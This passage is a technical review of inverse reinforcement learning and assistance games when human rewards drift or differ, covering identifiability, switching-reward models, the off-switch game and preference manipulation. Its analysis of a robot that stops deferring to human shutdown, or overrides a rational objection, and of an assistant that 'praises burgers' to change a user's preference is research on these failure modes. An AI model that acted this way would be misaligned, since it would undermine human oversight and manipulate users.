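Matching behaviour is enough if the system will work in the same environment as the demonstrators. Predicting what people would do in a new environment usually takes more knowledge of the reward itself. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show how little one environment can reveal, even to an observer who knows the person's policy exactly. They assume that the person maximizes reward plus a bonus for randomness, with weight λ. For any function v of the state, the reward

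r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

makes the policy π optimal, and v is then its value function. With two states and two actions, for example, the reward function consists of four numbers. The policy supplies only two, one probability for each state, so two numbers remain free.

The formula works for every policy that gives each action a positive probability, including the pooled action frequencies of people who want different things. So in a single environment, a reward that fits the frequencies perfectly is no evidence that the demonstrators shared it.

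Demonstrations from a second environment can determine the reward. If two people have the same reward function but different discount factors or transition probabilities, each person's policy gives a version of the formula with its own v. Setting the two versions equal produces a system of linear equations. Cao and colleagues prove that, if the two environments differ enough, at most one reward function fits both people, up to an added constant.

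*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) turns "differ enough" into a condition that a computer can check. The matrix of the linear system must have rank 2|S| − 1, where |S| is the number of states. In 100 randomly generated cases with 18 states and 5 actions, the matrix had the required rank of 35.

Both theorems assume that the two people have the same reward function, which can be partly checked using the equations. The random cases have 90 equations, one for each state-action pair. If the two people's rewards differ, the equations have a solution only when the difference lies in a particular 35-dimensional subspace of a 90-dimensional space. A difference picked at random would almost certainly lie outside it. But in practice, researchers estimate policies from finite data, and estimation errors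 also leave the equations without an exact solution. A researcher would therefore have to judge whether the mismatch was too large to be noise.

The check cannot detect some differences. Suppose there are two connected rooms, A and B, and at each step a person stays or moves. The reward depends only on the room they are in now, and λ is 1. The first person has a discount factor of 0. Their action cannot affect their present reward, so they stay or move with equal probability whichever room they prefer. The second person has a discount factor of 0.5 and gets 1 in room B and 0 in room A, so they choose the action that leads to B with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻⁰·⁵) ≈ 0.62. The rank condition holds here, and solving the equations gives both people a reward 1 higher in B than in A. The fit is exact, but the first person's estimated preference for B comes from the assumption that both people share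 a reward, and they might much prefer A.

Observing one person over time raises the same issue. Rolland and colleagues suggest that their results would also apply to a single expert in an environment that varies over time "(but with fixed reward)", which they consider especially relevant in economics and finance. An investor's responses to changing circumstances could reveal a lot about what they value. But if their preferences changed at the same time, the effects of the two changes would be mixed together.

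Cao and colleagues also consider episodes with a finite horizon. If the reward may depend on the time step, v can be any function of state and time before the end, so the reward remains unidentified. Assuming that the reward is the same at every step makes identification possible. The way a person's policy changes as the end approaches can then determine the reward up to a constant, provided that the horizon is long enough and the actions have varied enough effects.

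Even a shared reward sometimes cannot be identified. Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of experts is enough if the state includes something, such as the weather, that evolves independently of people's actions and of the rest of the state. For instance, a bonus for sunny days changes nobody's choices. But in a grid world with wind, demonstrations from four environments with different wind distributions were enough to train an optimal policy for new ones, although the reward was still not identified. This again requires the new environment to have the same reward as the old ones.

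Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, allow part of the reward to change. In their model, a person does a series of tasks, and the reward in task t is θ\* + Rₜ. The system knows Rₜ, which might be for parking a car, but not θ\*, which covers general principles such as courtesy to other drivers and stays the same in every task. If the system may choose the tasks, it can find θ\* to within ε after a number of demonstrations proportional to log(1/ε). It uses binary search, adding a known bonus or penalty to a state and observing whether the person stays there or leaves for a reference state worth 0.

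Suppose a state's true reward is 0.6, on a scale from −1 to 1. The first demonstration, with no bonus, shows that the reward is at least 0. Then the person changes their mind and the reward falls to −0.6. Each later demonstration halves the upper bound, to 0.5, then 0.25, and so on. After seven demonstrations the range is 0 to 1/64, and its midpoint is about 0.008. The theorem would bound the error at about 0.008, but the actual error is about 0.61. No demonstration contradicted another, so the system could not detect the change from the data.

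Amin and colleagues also consider tasks that the system does not choose. The system proposes a policy for each task, and the person demonstrates a better one whenever the proposal falls short by more than ε. For d reward parameters, the number of these mistakes is at most of order d² log(d/ε), even if an adversary picks the tasks. The algorithm keeps an ellipsoid (a stretched sphere) of candidates for θ\*. After each mistake, it discards the candidates on the wrong side of a plane through the centre, which shrinks the volume by at least a fixed proportion. The proof assumes that no cut removes θ\*. If the person's reward changes, an earlier cut may have removed the new value, and the limit on mistakes no longer applies.

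### How many demonstrations are enough

The guarantees above mostly concern an observer who knows each person's policy exactly. Zhu and colleagues, whose bound for comparisons appeared earlier, also give what they call the first bound for maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning from a limited number of demonstrations. Leaving out a small regularization term, it is

‖θ̂ − θ\*‖ ≤ C · N · √((d + log(1/δ)) / n),

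with probability at least 1 − δ. Here n counts demonstrations instead of comparisons, and N is the largest number of trajectories that can start from any one state. N can be enormous. With two actions at each of ten steps it is 1,024, and each extra step doubles it. The theorem assumes deterministic transitions and demonstrations sampled from Ziebart and colleagues' model with the same θ\*.

If the demonstrators don't share one θ\*, the estimate can still converge, but to a value that is wrong for all of them. Suppose the people in the two-room example enter their preferred room with probability 0.88. The true difference between the options is then 2 for one group and −2 for the other, but the estimated difference will be close to 0, as with Alice's pooled answers. Its standard error will be about 0.2 after 100 demonstrations and 0.02 after 10,000, so more data makes the estimate look more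 precise without bringing it closer to either group's true difference.

Recent work has improved or relaxed other parts of these bounds. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the errors in earlier guarantees shrank only in proportion to 1/√n, and that recovering the reward parameters required demonstrations covering all the states. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) contains a proof that explicitly uses independence. If each trajectory visits a given state with probability at least p, then n independent trajectories all miss it with probability at most (1 − p)ⁿ. Summing this bound over |S| states shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, n ≥ log(|S|/δ)/p trajectories are enough to see every state that the expert can reach. For 100 states, p = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, 153 trajectories are enough.

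The power n comes from multiplying n equal bounds, so the proof needs independent trajectories from one expert policy. A commuter who repeats the first day's route out of habit provides 153 trajectories but perhaps only one independent choice of route. If the commuter wants different things in different months, there is no single policy for p to describe.

*Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) drops the requirement that observations be independent, since each state in a demonstration depends on the one before. It still estimates one expert policy and reconstructs one reward from it. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) divides the error in the recovered reward into errors in the estimated policy and the estimated Q-function. When demonstrations from different people are pooled, both errors could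 be small, but the recovered reward would describe an average that matches no actual demonstrator.

Other guarantees let the environment or the demonstrators vary. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) first collect demonstrations under each available set of transition probabilities, then choose each further set to reduce uncertainty about the reward. They prove a bound on how well the learned reward transfers to any transition probabilities, with a rate that does not depend on the number of available sets. Because each choice depends on earlier demonstrations, the environments do not come from a fixed distribution, but the method still estimates a single expert reward.

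*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) combines demonstrations from several imperfect demonstrators, using limits on how far each one falls short of the best possible return. This allows for differences in skill, but it measures everyone's shortfall against a common reward. If that reward favours the left room, a person who goes right has a shortfall of 1 and is indistinguishable from someone who wanted to go left and failed.

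## Inverse reinforcement learning with several or changing rewards

Giving up the single reward does not help unless another assumption takes its place, because a reward that may change freely at every step can explain any behaviour. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, start from a version of Cao and colleagues' formula that allows everything to vary with time. Take any policy πₜ that gives every action a positive probability, and any function vₜ of the state that is zero at the end. Then the reward

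rₜ(s, a) = log πₜ(a | s) + vₜ(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) vₜ₊₁(s′)

makes πₜ optimal for someone who maximizes reward plus a bonus for randomness. The simplest choice is v = 0, which gives rₜ = log πₜ. If a person goes left with probability 0.88 on Monday and 0.12 on Tuesday, the reward for going left is −0.13 on Monday and −2.12 on Tuesday. The fit is perfect, but it only restates what the person did, and it predicts nothing about Wednesday.

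The assumption of a single fixed reward can be tested against data. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, presents a test from economics called Afriat's theorem. Given a shopper's purchases at various prices, it determines whether maximizing one unchanging utility function could have produced them all. Suppose that in January salads cost $3 and burgers cost $2, and Alice spends $12 on four salads. In June the prices are swapped, and she spends $12 on four burgers. Each time, she could have bought four of the other item for $8, so her January purchase implies that she preferred the salads and her June purchase implies that she preferred the burgers. No single utility function that increases with quantity fits both purchases. But the basic test assumes that she always chooses perfectly, so she would also fail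 it if her preferences were fixed and one of the purchases was careless.

Methods for learning several or changing rewards fall between these extremes. Each of them holds something other than the reward constant.

### One reward for each demonstration

The mildest change is to allow a few reward functions and assign each demonstration to one of them. *An Offline Time-aware Apprenticeship Learning Framework for Evolving Reward Functions* (Yang, Gao and Chi, 2023) describes two early methods. Babes and colleagues (2011) used expectation-maximization, which alternates between calculating the probability that each demonstration came from each reward function and refitting each reward function to the demonstrations, weighted by those probabilities. Choi and Kim (2012) used a Dirichlet process, a prior that always leaves some probability for a new reward function, so the researcher need not fix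 the number in advance.

If wₖ is the share of demonstrations that come from reward parameter θₖ, the likelihood becomes

P(data) = ∏ᵢ Σₖ wₖ · P(ζᵢ | θₖ).

This method solves the problem of the two halls in a row, where half the people prefer left and half prefer right. Suppose people take their preferred turn with probability 0.88 in each hall. Someone who goes left twice then has a probability of 1 / (1 + e⁻⁴) ≈ 0.98 of belonging to the group that prefers left. With only one hall, the method could not separate the groups, because an equal mixture of them goes left half the time, as indifferent people would.

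The reward still has to stay the same within each demonstration, and the order of the demonstrations makes no difference. Given Alice's choices, such a method could find one cluster that favours refusing and another that favours ordering, but it could not show that the second replaced the first.

### Rewards that switch partway through

Yang and colleagues give two examples of rewards that change during a task. People saving for retirement move from risky to safe investments as they age, and doctors treat a patient with sepsis differently as the illness progresses. But as with Alice's hunger at breakfast time, a fixed reward might explain both changes if the state included the saver's age or the stage of the illness.

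Ke, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency*, model an animal that switches between hidden modes, each with its own reward function. Their method, SWIRL, gives a sequence of modes z₁, z₂, … and actions a probability proportional to

P(z₁) · ∏ P(zₜ₊₁ | zₜ, sₜ) · ∏ π(aₜ | sₜ, zₜ).

The first product describes the switches between modes, which may depend on the animal's location, and the second describes its actions. Summing over all possible mode sequences gives the likelihood of the observed behaviour. In the full version, the reward and policy also depend on the previous location. Ke and colleagues treat an earlier method by Nguyen and colleagues (2015) as the special case without this dependence.

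The researchers applied SWIRL to ten thirsty mice that moved freely through a dark 127-node labyrinth for seven hours. A port at one end of the maze supplied water at most once every 90 seconds. They divided the recordings into 238 sequences of 500 time points and fitted the model to 80 percent of them. The model fitted best with three modes, with high rewards for reaching water, going home and exploring. On the remaining sequences, models with switching rewards predicted behaviour better than a model with one fixed reward, and adding memory to the model improved the predictions further.

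Memory also explained some behaviour that might otherwise look like a change of goal. In the exploring mode, on a scale from 0 to 1, the reward was 0.4 for staying at the port, 1.0 for leaving it and 0.7 for arriving at it. This is a fixed reward that depends on where the mouse has just been. In a simulation with known rewards, only the version with both memory and location-dependent switching recovered them accurately.

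In another dataset, researchers recorded dopamine, a brain chemical linked to reward, while mice wandered around an empty arena. These recordings provided a partial check on the inferred rewards, whose correlation with dopamine was 0.48 in one of the five modes but only 0.04 in another. Some of the inferred reward functions therefore have much better support than others.

SWIRL lets the reward change, but only by switching among a fixed set of reward functions according to a fixed rule. It can predict that a mouse will want water again, but not that a mouse will develop a goal no mouse has had before.

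### Weights that drift

Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, studied the same labyrinth but let the reward change gradually. Their reward is a weighted sum of K "goal maps", each of which gives every location a value:

rₜ(s) = Σₖ αₖ,ₜ · uₖ(s), with αₖ,ₜ = αₖ,ₜ₋₁ + noise.

The maps uₖ stay fixed while the weights αₖ,ₜ drift. For 127 locations, 20 time steps and two maps, the model has 294 numbers to learn, compared with 2,540 if every location could have a separate reward at every step. Small noise restricts the model further by keeping each weight close to its previous value.

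For the thirsty mice, the researchers fitted the model to 160 trips through the maze and tested it on 40 others. Fitting produced a water map and a home map. Water was the most rewarding location at first, but home became more rewarding after about six seconds. The model predicted the test trips much better than two fixed-reward methods. The reward in those methods depended only on location, so the comparison does not rule out a fixed reward that also depends on whether the mouse has drunk.

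In this model, the weights drift during a trip, but every trip has the same weights at the same number of seconds after the start. The researchers used a clustering algorithm to select trips similar enough for this assumption to be reasonable, and they say the method needs more than a hundred trajectories. Alice's change between January and June happened once, so there is no set of similar cases from which to learn its course.

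Researchers disagree about whether animals' goals change gradually or abruptly. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) reports that, on several animal datasets, modeling goals as switching abruptly gives better predictions than modeling them as varying smoothly. *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) again lets the weights on shared features vary over time, but it can calculate the rewards only when the states are discrete.

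### The fewest changes that fit

Shehab and colleagues do not assume a particular form of drift. Their first method finds a reward sequence that explains a policy with the fewest switches. It works backwards from the end, extending each interval for as long as one constant reward can explain the behaviour, and they prove that this gives the minimum number of switches.

They tested this method on a simulated 5-by-5 grid with 50 time steps and five true switches, repeating the test with ten different reward functions. Given the exact policy, it found all five switches. With a limited number of demonstrations, it found fewer:

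| Demonstrations | Average number of switches found |
|---|---|
| 200,000 | 1.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.5 |
| 4,000,000 | 4.8 |
| 8,000,000 | 5.0 |

The method selects the simplest explanation within the margin of error, so with little data it tends to return a reward that hardly changes. Such a result is weak evidence that the reward is stable, particularly for a real person, who will never supply a million demonstrations.

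Their second method looks for rewards that combine as few features as possible, without knowing the features beforehand. To test whether the learned rewards transferred, they computed the best policy for each reward in two altered grids and measured how well that policy predicted behaviour under the true reward. In the table, higher (less negative) log-likelihoods are better.

| Reward used | Grid with barriers | Grid with "sticky" cells |
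|---|---|---|
| True changing reward | −1.250 | −1.222 |
| Few shared features | −1.252 | −1.244 |
| Ashwood and colleagues' method | −1.355 | −1.278 |
| One fixed reward | −1.324 | −1.328 |

The method with few features came close to the true reward in both grids. Ashwood and colleagues' method did worse than a fixed reward in the grid with barriers, so allowing the reward to change does not guarantee better predictions in a new environment.

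These methods also differ in whether they assume the agent expects its reward to change. Shehab and colleagues assume that the agent foresees every future change in its reward, while Ashwood and colleagues and Ke and colleagues model mice that plan as if their present reward will last. If a mouse turns towards home, planning on its present reward implies that it already values being home. If it foresees changes in its reward, it may not value being home yet but expect to by the time it gets there.

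### Tracking a reward that jumps

Another approach is to keep updating an estimate while giving older evidence less weight. Suppose an observer keeps an estimate p of the probability that Alice chooses refusal, and after each answer y (1 for refusing, 0 for ordering) adds μ(y − p) to it. If μ is 1/n for the n-th answer, the estimate is the ordinary average, which ends at 0.5 after her 200 answers. If μ stays at 0.1, the expected error shrinks by a tenth with every answer. After Alice's true probability jumps from 0.88 to 0.12, the expected error falls from 0.76 to below 0.08 within 22 answers. But the estimate keeps fluctuating, with a standard deviation of about 0.07. A smaller μ would reduce the fluctuations but slow the response to the next jump.

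Krishnamurthy and Yin (2021), in *Langevin Dynamics for Adaptive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms*, estimate a whole reward function using an algorithm with a constant step size. Their observer sees how agents' parameters change during learning, rather than demonstrations of a finished policy. The algorithm generates random samples that concentrate where the reward is high. The reward jumps between several functions according to a Markov chain that the observer does not know.

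They analyse rewards that jump more slowly than the algorithm adapts, at the same speed, or faster. When the speeds match, the estimate behaves like a random process even in the limit of small steps, and the rules of that process switch whenever the reward does. These are limiting results, so they do not bound the error after a given number of observations.

### Demonstrators who are still learning

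All these methods attribute changes in behaviour to changes in reward, but people also change their behaviour as they learn. Giles and Chan found that their simulated learner misled an observer who assumed it had stopped learning, but also that learning can reveal a fixed reward. In their example, one button usually gives an apple and the other usually gives a banana. In the extreme case, each button gives either fruit with equal probability, so an experienced person's choice of button reveals nothing about which fruit they like.

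A beginner may still react to the first result. Suppose their estimate for the button they pressed becomes 1 after a fruit they like and −1 after the other fruit, and their choices follow the Boltzmann model with β = 2. They then press the same button again with probability 0.88 after a fruit they like and 0.12 after one they don't. If both preferences were equally likely beforehand, an observer who sees them get an apple and press the same button again can be 88 percent confident that they prefer apples. An observer who expects the reward to change might instead take the same behaviour as a sign of whether the person's liking for the button has changed.

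The observer doesn't need a perfect model of how the person learns. In Giles and Chan's grid world, an observer with a moderately wrong learning model often gave the true reward a probability of at least 20 percent, up from 4 percent at the start. These were all simulations, and the observer always knew how random the person's choices were.

*Learning from a Learner* (Jacq et al., 2019) makes a stronger assumption. According to Giles and Chan, it assumes that a learner's later actions are better than the earlier ones, and infers the reward from these comparisons. Applied to Alice, the method would treat her June choices as an improvement and infer that she had preferred ordering fast food all along.

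### Demonstrators who give in to temptation

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) presents a model that could support the opposite conclusion. The model uses hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of an outcome d steps away by 1 + kd. If k = 1 and each step is a day, a person prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, which is worth only $55 now. But they prefer $110 in 31 days, worth $3.44 now, to $100 in 30 days, worth $3.23. On day 30 they will switch to the $100, although neither their utilities nor k has changed.

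Such a person acts differently depending on whether they foresee this. In the researchers' example, a "naive" person sets out for a vegetarian cafe by the shortest route, passes a donut shop and goes in. A "sophisticated" person with similar preferences takes a longer route to avoid the donut shop. Alice's January request resembles the longer route if she made it because she expected to be tempted.

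Evans and colleagues infer a person's utilities, beliefs, discounting and randomness together. In one test, a person ate at the donut shop twice and at the cafe once. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the cafe, whereas a model without inconsistent discounting inferred a preference for donuts. This is only modest support for a cafe preference, but the probability rises if the prior makes very random behaviour less likely.

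In an experiment with 120 people, participants who had seen earlier evidence that the person in the example preferred the cafe rated explanations involving temptation highest. The model's inferences therefore resemble ordinary human judgement, but the experiment cannot show that this judgement is right, because the person was hypothetical.

### Changed values or changed beliefs

Suppose someone used to choose the cafe over the donut shop with probability 0.88 and now does so with probability 0.12. In the Boltzmann model with β = 1, the cafe's advantage has gone from 2 to −2. At least three explanations fit:

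- Their tastes have changed, so a meal at the cafe is now worth 2 less than a donut.
- They still value the meal at 2 more than a donut, but now believe that the cafe has closed for good, and a wasted walk there is worth 2 less.
- They still value the meal at 2 more when they choose in advance, but their new route passes the donut shop, and at the door the immediate pleasure of a donut outweighs this.

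All three give every possible record of their daily choices the same probability. More days of the same data would therefore leave the relative probabilities of the explanations exactly where the prior put them. Other kinds of evidence can separate them. The table gives the probability of choosing the cafe under two new conditions:

| Explanation | Usual choice | After learning that the cafe is open | Choosing a week ahead, without that news |
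|---|---|---|---|
| Changed tastes | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| False belief | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Temptation | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.88 |

If the person goes back to the cafe after learning that it is open, that choice multiplies the odds that they had a false belief rather than changed tastes by about 7.4. Three such choices multiply the odds by about 400. A researcher could also ask what the person believes, or check whether the change followed an event that would have misled them, such as a "closed" sign on the door.

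With animals, experimenters have to rely on controlling what the animals need and what they can find out. Ashwood and colleagues also studied a second group of ten mice, which had unrestricted access to water, and the model found no water map for them. This may be because thirst creates the reward for visiting the port, or because the second group's maze had no port, which left those mice with no reason to believe that there was water to find. Testing mice that are not thirsty in a maze with a working port would help to separate the two explanations.

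## Assistance games and the human's fixed reward parameter

The methods so far watch people and infer a reward from their behaviour. In an assistance game, the learner acts alongside the person while it works out what they want, so it can ask questions and respond to corrections. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defined the standard version. It consists of:

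- a set of world states s, with actions a_H for the human and a_R for the robot
- transition probabilities T(s′ | s, a_H, a_R)
- a set of possible "static reward parameters" θ
- a reward R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which both players receive
- a distribution P₀(s₀, θ) over the starting state and θ
- a discount factor γ.

The game starts with a single draw of s₀ and θ from P₀. Both players know P₀, but only the human sees θ. The reward depends on θ, but T changes only the state, so nothing that happens in the game can alter θ.

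In the researchers' example, the human makes two office supplies, then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. If θ is 0.49, a human acting alone would make two staples, worth 1.02, instead of one of each, worth 1. But a robot that saw two staples would make 90 more, worth 45.9, while one that saw one of each would make 50 of each, worth 50. The human therefore does better overall by making one of each, giving up 0.02 to teach the robot. In the optimal solution, the human makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55.

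The lesson is useful only if θ stays the same until the robot acts. If θ had fallen to 0.2 by then, the mixed batch would still be worth 50, but 90 staples would be worth 72.

### The part of the hidden state that never moves

In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the agent cannot see the whole state. It keeps a belief, a probability for each possible hidden state, and updates it after every observation. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that any assistance game reduces to a POMDP whose states are pairs (s, θ) of a world state and a reward parameter. Its single decision-maker is an imaginary coordinator who cannot see θ. The coordinator tells the robot which action to take and tells the human which action to take for each possible θ. The two players can therefore act optimally using only the current world state and the robot's belief about θ, plus, for the human, θ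 itself.

The transition probabilities of this POMDP are

P(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a_H, a_R) = T(s′ | s, a_H, a_R) · 1[θ′ = θ],

where the last factor is 1 if θ′ equals θ and 0 otherwise. This factor is the fixed-reward assumption. It makes the belief update a simple multiplication: after the human acts, the new probability of each θ is proportional to its old probability times P(a_H | s, θ).

With three human actions and ten values of θ, the coordinator can choose from 3¹⁰ = 59,049 instructions for the human alone. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, removed this exponential growth by using the fact that the human has full information. Their method also works for humans who are not perfectly rational.

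*Benefits of assistance over reward learning* (Shah et al., 2020) proved that finding the robot's best response is also a POMDP if the human's policy is given. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein et al., 2025) built its method on this result.

### Evidence, questions and the off switch

Suppose Alice prefers either salads or burgers, her assistant starts with a probability of 0.5 for each, and she picks her preferred meal with probability 0.88. After she picks a salad once, the assistant's probability that she prefers salads rises to 0.88, and after a second salad it rises to 0.98. A surprising choice can lower the assistant's confidence, but evidence cannot reduce the reward the assistant expects to earn, because the assistant could always ignore it.

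If θ is fixed, the human's answers also stay useful. Suppose the assistant earns 1 for each day it serves the meal she prefers and 0 otherwise, and never sees her reaction to a meal. If it guesses, it is right half the time. If it asks once and she answers truthfully, it is right every day and earns 50 more over 100 days.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, applied the same reasoning to shutdown. A robot is considering an action with utility U for the human, who knows U. The robot can act at once, switch itself off for a utility of 0, or propose the action and wait while the human either allows it or switches the robot off. If π(U) is the probability that the human allows the action, the advantage of waiting over the robot's best alternative is

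Δ = E[π(U) · U] − max{E[U], 0}.

A rational human allows the action exactly when U is at least 0. "The Off-Switch Game" proves that Δ is never negative when the human is rational, and is positive if the robot also thinks U could be positive or negative. For example, if U is 2 with probability 0.7 and −2 with probability 0.3, acting at once is worth 0.8 on average and waiting is worth 1.4.

The result changes if the human makes mistakes. Suppose the human allows a good action with probability 0.88 and a bad one with probability 0.12. If p is the robot's probability that U is 2, acting at once is worth 4p − 2 and waiting is worth about 2p − 0.24. Waiting is best only when p is between 0.12 and 0.88, so the robot defers only when the human is more likely than the robot to judge the action correctly. The researchers give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool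 and should not offer the toddler an off switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise proves that when the human has bounded rationality, the robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

Under a fixed θ, this kind of deference can end as the robot gathers evidence. Two independent observations favouring the action, each with the same 0.88 reliability, would raise p from 0.5 to 0.98, where the robot no longer waits.

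The theorem requires not only a rational human but also that the same U determines both her decision and the payoff. Suppose the robot predicts that if Alice objects to an action today, she will favour it tomorrow with probability 0.9, and that the payoff depends on her preference tomorrow. An action she objects to today is then worth 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 2 = 1.6 on average. Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 1.6 = 1.88, compared with 1.4 for waiting, so the robot overrides her even though it is uncertain and she is rational. The published game excludes this case. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) makes this explicit by having nature choose U before anyone else moves, and *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* leaves a dynamic version to future work.

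### A preference that drifts by itself

Now suppose Alice's preference flips each night with probability 0.1, whatever the assistant does. The factor 1[θ′ = θ] becomes 0.9 if θ stays the same and 0.1 if it flips. If the assistant knows these probabilities, the problem is still a POMDP with the same number of states, and the same algorithms can solve it. The only change to the belief update is an extra step each night, which turns a probability b into 0.9b + 0.1(1 − b).

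This step makes old evidence less useful. A truthful answer is still right after n nights with probability (1 + 0.8ⁿ)/2, which is 0.90 after one night, 0.66 after five and 0.55 after ten. The total value of one question, compared with guessing, is

0.5 × (1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + …) = 2.5,

however long the assistant works for her. With a fixed preference it was 50 over 100 days. If asking costs 0.5, the best policy over a long period is to ask every four days.

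Drift therefore strengthens the case for learning while acting. Reward learning usually collects evidence first and then optimizes. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) credits Shah and colleagues with showing that an assistant that solves the game can satisfy preferences better than traditional reward learning. In Alice's case, over 100 days and after subtracting the penalty for asking, asking once at the start gains about 2, while asking every four days gains about 24. If her preference were fixed, one question would be enough.

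Drift can also preserve deference. In the off-switch example with an error-prone human, suppose the sign of U flips with probability 0.15 before each new proposal. The robot can never be more than 85 percent sure that the next action is good, however much it has learned, so it never becomes confident enough to act without waiting for the human. A robot that wrongly assumed U was fixed would become that confident.

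### A preference that the assistant can move

Carroll and colleagues put θ inside the transition probabilities, P(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), so that the system's action a can change it. Suppose Alice's preference no longer drifts. A burger is worth 1 to her if she prefers burgers, a salad is worth 0.6 if she prefers salads, and the other meal is worth 0 in each case. The assistant may spend a day asking what she prefers, or a day praising burgers, after which she is certain to prefer them. It serves no meal on either kind of day. Over ten days, with both preferences equally likely at the start, the average totals are:

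| Plan | Valued by her preference on the day | Valued by her original preference |
|---|---|---|
| Serve burgers every day | 5 | 5 |
| Ask, then serve what she prefers | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| Praise burgers, then serve them | 9 | 4.5 |

If each meal is scored by her preference that day, the optimal solution is to change her preference. The assistant doesn't need to learn her original preference, because it knows what she will want after the change. The POMDP can be solved either way, but someone must first decide which preference to score the meals by. A later section takes up that question.

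The length of the task matters too. If the assistant already knows that Alice prefers salads, changing her mind is worthwhile only if the task lasts at least three days, because later days have to make up for the day spent on praise. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this result for problems with two reward functions, no randomness in the transitions and no way to reverse the change. Influencing the person is optimal over a long enough horizon if the long-run average reward after the change is higher than any policy could achieve without it.

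An assistant that assumes a fixed θ would misread the effects of its own influence. An online discussion, *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins*, considers a person who is forced to take heroin. In the standard game, the person may want heroin in one episode and not in another, but θ cannot change within an episode, so the assistant has to find one reward function that explains the person's behaviour both before and after taking it. Similarly, if Alice starts choosing burgers after the praise, the assistant might conclude that she had liked them all along. The same discussion concedes that people learning new preferences is a challenge that assistance games "don't even come close to addressing".

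### A person who is still learning

People may also be unsure what they like. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) models a person who finds out by trying things. A multi-armed bandit is a choice between several options, or arms, each of which gives random rewards with an unknown average. In each round the person suggests an arm, the robot pulls that arm or another, and the person sees the reward. The robot sees the person's suggestions but not the rewards.

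θ, which sets the arms' average rewards, is again drawn once. The hidden state now also includes what the person has learned, which changes over time and depends partly on the robot's choices. This is the same separation between a fixed reward and changing behaviour that Giles and Chan later studied in inverse reinforcement learning.

If the person already knows θ, helping is easy. Suppose their suggestions are independent and they suggest the best arm more often than any other. Chan and colleagues prove that a robot that always pulls the most-suggested arm has finite expected regret, even over an unlimited number of rounds. With two arms whose average rewards differ by 1, and suggestions that are right 88 percent of the time, their bound is about 2.9. But if the person's preference reversed after 100 rounds, this robot would keep pulling the arm they used to prefer for roughly another 100.

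The same robot can fail permanently with someone who is still learning, even though θ is fixed. Suppose the person always suggests the arm with the best average reward so far. A bad first result may make them stop suggesting the better arm, and if the robot keeps copying them, neither will try it again. The researchers prove that a robot can avoid this by trying every arm occasionally, and less often over time, provided that the person most often suggests whichever arm has done best so far.

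A person who learns badly can be easy to help. Someone following "win-stay-lose-shift" repeats an arm after a reward of 1 and switches after a reward of 0. Alone, they never stop returning to worse arms. But a robot helping them can infer the last reward exactly from their next suggestion, so it can follow the best possible bandit strategy. In simulations with four arms and 50 rounds, win-stay-lose-shift with assistance had an average regret of 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best policy without assistance. More generally, policies whose early suggestions revealed more about the best arm had lower regret with assistance (a correlation of −0.82).

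The robot needs a reasonable model of how the person learns. When it assumed the person already knew their preferences, it did worse than no assistance for four of the five learning policies. All five were simple simulated policies, so the results are weak evidence of how well the method would work with real people.

In another version, the robot had to choose between pulling an arm itself and letting the person pull one. It learned to try the arms on the person's behalf, watch what they chose, and then pull the arm that seemed best. The robot's exploration influences the person's later choices, but θ is fixed, so it helps them find what was already best for them. If someone's tastes form through exposure, the same strategy could create the preference the robot later satisfies.

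### One house per episode in Minecraft

Early assistance games had few possible goals, usually around ten or fewer. Laidlaw and colleagues built one in the block-building game Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Only the person can see the goal θ, which is a house on an 11-by-10-by-10 grid. The reward is +1 for each correct block placed or removed and −1 for each wrong one. The program samples a house at the start of each episode and keeps it until the end.

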